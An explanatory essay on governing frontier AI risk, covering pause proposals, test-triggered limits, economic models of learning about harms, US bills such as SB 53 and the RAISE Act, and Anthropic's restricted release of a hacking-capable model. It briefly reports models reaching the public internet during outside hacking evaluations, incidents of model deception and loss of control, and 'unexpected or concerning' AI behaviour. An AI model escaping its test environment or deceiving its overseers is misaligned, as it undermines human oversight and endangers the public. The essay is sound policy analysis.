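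Some heads of AI companies now support a pause. Martin reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a pause to allow time for better safeguards, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind echoed him. thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Developers' admissions that their own safeguards are inadequate are significant, although a pause could also benefit companies already ahead. Other executives say no slowdown is necessary.

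The main difficulty with a halt is the standard of proof for lifting it. A halt prevents the use that could build a safety record, so proof of safety would have to come from understanding how the models work. Nobody understands a frontier model nearly as well as biologists understood the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. A halt that requires such proof could last for decades, which its supporters may accept to avoid extinction.

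A halt could also make progress less steady. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods while training stopped, they could apply several years of improvements at once when training resumed. OpenAI's delayed gains in pretraining may have produced a smaller jump of this kind in 2026. To prevent such a jump, a halt would have to cover computing power as well as training, and every country with a leading developer would have to enforce it.

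### Limits triggered by test results

Others want governments or companies to set limits in advance that take effect only if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon without specified safeguards. Anthropic's two risk thresholds for biology work this way.

People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on such a rule. A sceptic who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon expects the limit never to apply, and so has little to object to beyond the cost of the tests. The rule also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the government can set it without estimating a probability.

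The rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, was too small to detect even a large effect reliably. A limit that applied only after such a trial had found a clear effect would often come too late. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, which is little evidence of whether it could practise law. A sensible threshold would therefore be low enough to allow for abilities the tests miss, with a quick second test for models that cross it.

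Advocates of a halt add that a company can rewrite its own limits as its models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, which is a good argument for putting the triggers for a pause into law, where they would bind every developer in the country.

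### A model in which waiting brings knowledge

Economists have tried to calculate how quickly society should adopt a technology that might lead to disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of eventually causing a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer increases with the technology's capability.

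Time without a disaster is good news in this model. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, so after t quiet years the odds that it is still to come are

μ(t)/(1 − μ(t)) = [μ(0)/(1 − μ(0))] × e^(−λt)

A sector should switch when its gain in the current year exceeds μλη times what it would lose by being stuck with the technology after a disaster, where η is the chance that it could not switch back. The loss includes all future damage, with later years counting for less.

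In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The annual damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% |
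|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. With future income discounted at 4% a year, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. When a disaster would do little damage compared with a sector's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

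Companies left to themselves would switch to the new technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology until a set date out of the sectors where it could do the most harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and they stress how uncertain such numbers are, so the periods of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The speed of learning matters even more. If a coming disaster took an average of two years to arrive instead of 20, the slower-improving technology could reach every sector in less than 12 years.

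### Gans's reply that learning may require use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed however many sectors use it. They assumed this for simplicity, and because people may recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which evidence of harm comes only from use.

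His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is an 11% chance that AI is harmful and does damage of 10 per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, full use loses 0.1 per period on average, so society should not use AI at all.

Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that people could then stop. The first period still loses 0.1 on average. But there is an 89% chance that AI is harmless, in which case the second period brings a benefit of 1. The total is

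−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.70

Trying AI is now worthwhile even though it loses on average in the first period. If people cannot later reduce their use, they should start smaller. If the probability of discovering harm equals the share of full use, the best share is about 44%.

| How harm comes to light | Can use be reduced again? | Best use in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | None | 0 |
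| Through use | Yes | Full | 0.70 |
| Through use | No | 44% | 0.09 |
| In a laboratory, half the time | Yes or no | None | 0.36 |

Full use, if reversible, remains worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 17%. A sign error in Gans's 2024 draft would put this limit at 21%, but his derivation gives about 17%.

The two sides' advice depends mainly on whether evidence of harm can emerge without widespread use. Waiting is valuable if it can. Otherwise, waiting only delays the discovery, and the best policy is to use the technology on a scale small enough that any harm would be tolerable.

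The answer depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption of education and job losses as Gans's examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes from experience at OpenAI that some failures appear only across the full range of ways people use models. But for harms such as an engineered pandemic, only laboratory evidence is acceptable, and Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the better guide.

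Laboratory tests can cause accidents too. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet while outside evaluators were testing their hacking abilities, in one case at the British government's AI Security Institute. A government that relies on laboratory tests to learn about AI therefore needs rules for how they are run.

Both models also assume that a quiet period is evidence of safety, which is true only if someone would notice a disaster or its early signs. In July 2026, OpenAI had not yet discovered several incidents from June, so an observer who grew more confident because June seemed quiet would have been wrong. Better monitoring makes both waiting and using the technology more informative.

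In a 2024 commentary, Gans recommends running small experiments and making adoption easier to reverse. In another paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. But liability is weak against the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

### Where American rules place the burden of proof

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have judged the risk first, but they would not have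 had to prove that their models were safe, because the state would have had to prove a violation in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. Casper and colleagues quote his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Yet he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

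His point about size was fair, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers. His demand for evidence was a better argument against the ban on risky releases than against the audits and safety plans, which would have produced some of that evidence.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on new models before release, and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot block a release because a model looks dangerous.

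The law defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to California rather than Australia. A law designed to help people learn from near misses would need a lower threshold.

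New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

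Proposals in Congress differ more widely. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provision on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

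| Measure | Status | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | An unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the state would have to prove in court |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing based on the risk itself |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing based on the risk itself |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Introduced in 2025 | Failure to take part in federal testing |
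| Anthropic's draft | Under revision in October 2026 | An imminent catastrophic risk, which the government would have to prove in court |

Anthropic's standard would be very hard to meet with a short record. A test might show that a model could help someone carry out a large attack, but not that an attack was imminent. Salazar needed only a "threat" of serious harm to suspend deepwater drilling, and he could cite a recent disaster. The draft's high standard would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and a court would review the evidence before the government acted. But the standard would leave nearly all decisions about a new and untested ability to the company that built the model. A lower standard for short suspensions and a higher one for long bans would better fit the evidence from a short record.

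Other countries are also preparing laws. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach gives Australia's government more reason to introduce the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June, the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

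Although no law required it to, Anthropic limited access on the basis of a test result, without waiting for an accident. Supporters of triggered limits want developers to behave this way. Anthropic could also withdraw access from anyone who misused the model, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's concern was therefore at least partly justified, although the review could not establish how many attacks a general release in April would have caused.

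The difference between finding and exploiting software flaws matters for the wider dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated flaw-finding tends to help defenders more than attackers, because software makers can search their own products first. A model that mainly improves exploitation is less reassuring, because attackers can use it against public flaws that slow or careless owners have not repaired. Defenders can also use a working exploit to see which repairs are urgent, but they still have to make the repairs.

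Even if nobody had learned anything new about the model during the two months, each repair made its later release less dangerous. The earlier calculation of the value of waiting leaves out this benefit. But the time for repairs was short, because if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers could be expected to reach the same level by about November. In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned of a "limited window" to strengthen cyberdefences, which might last only months, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

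Restricting access disadvantages the defenders who are left out. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the owners of neglected software are probably the least likely to join a selective programme or to act quickly on its findings. This is the strongest argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for giving defenders wide access. But wide access conflicts with keeping the tool from attackers, unless the developer can reliably tell attackers from defenders.

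Anthropic has kept a form of the restriction. In November it released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The decision to release Fable 5 in June depended more on confidence in its safeguards than on new evidence that the model's abilities were harmless. Epoch AI's review of hacking ability could not provide that confidence. To judge whether two months were enough, outsiders would need to know what share of the discovered flaws the software's owners had fixed by 9 June, and how often skilled attackers could get past the safeguards.
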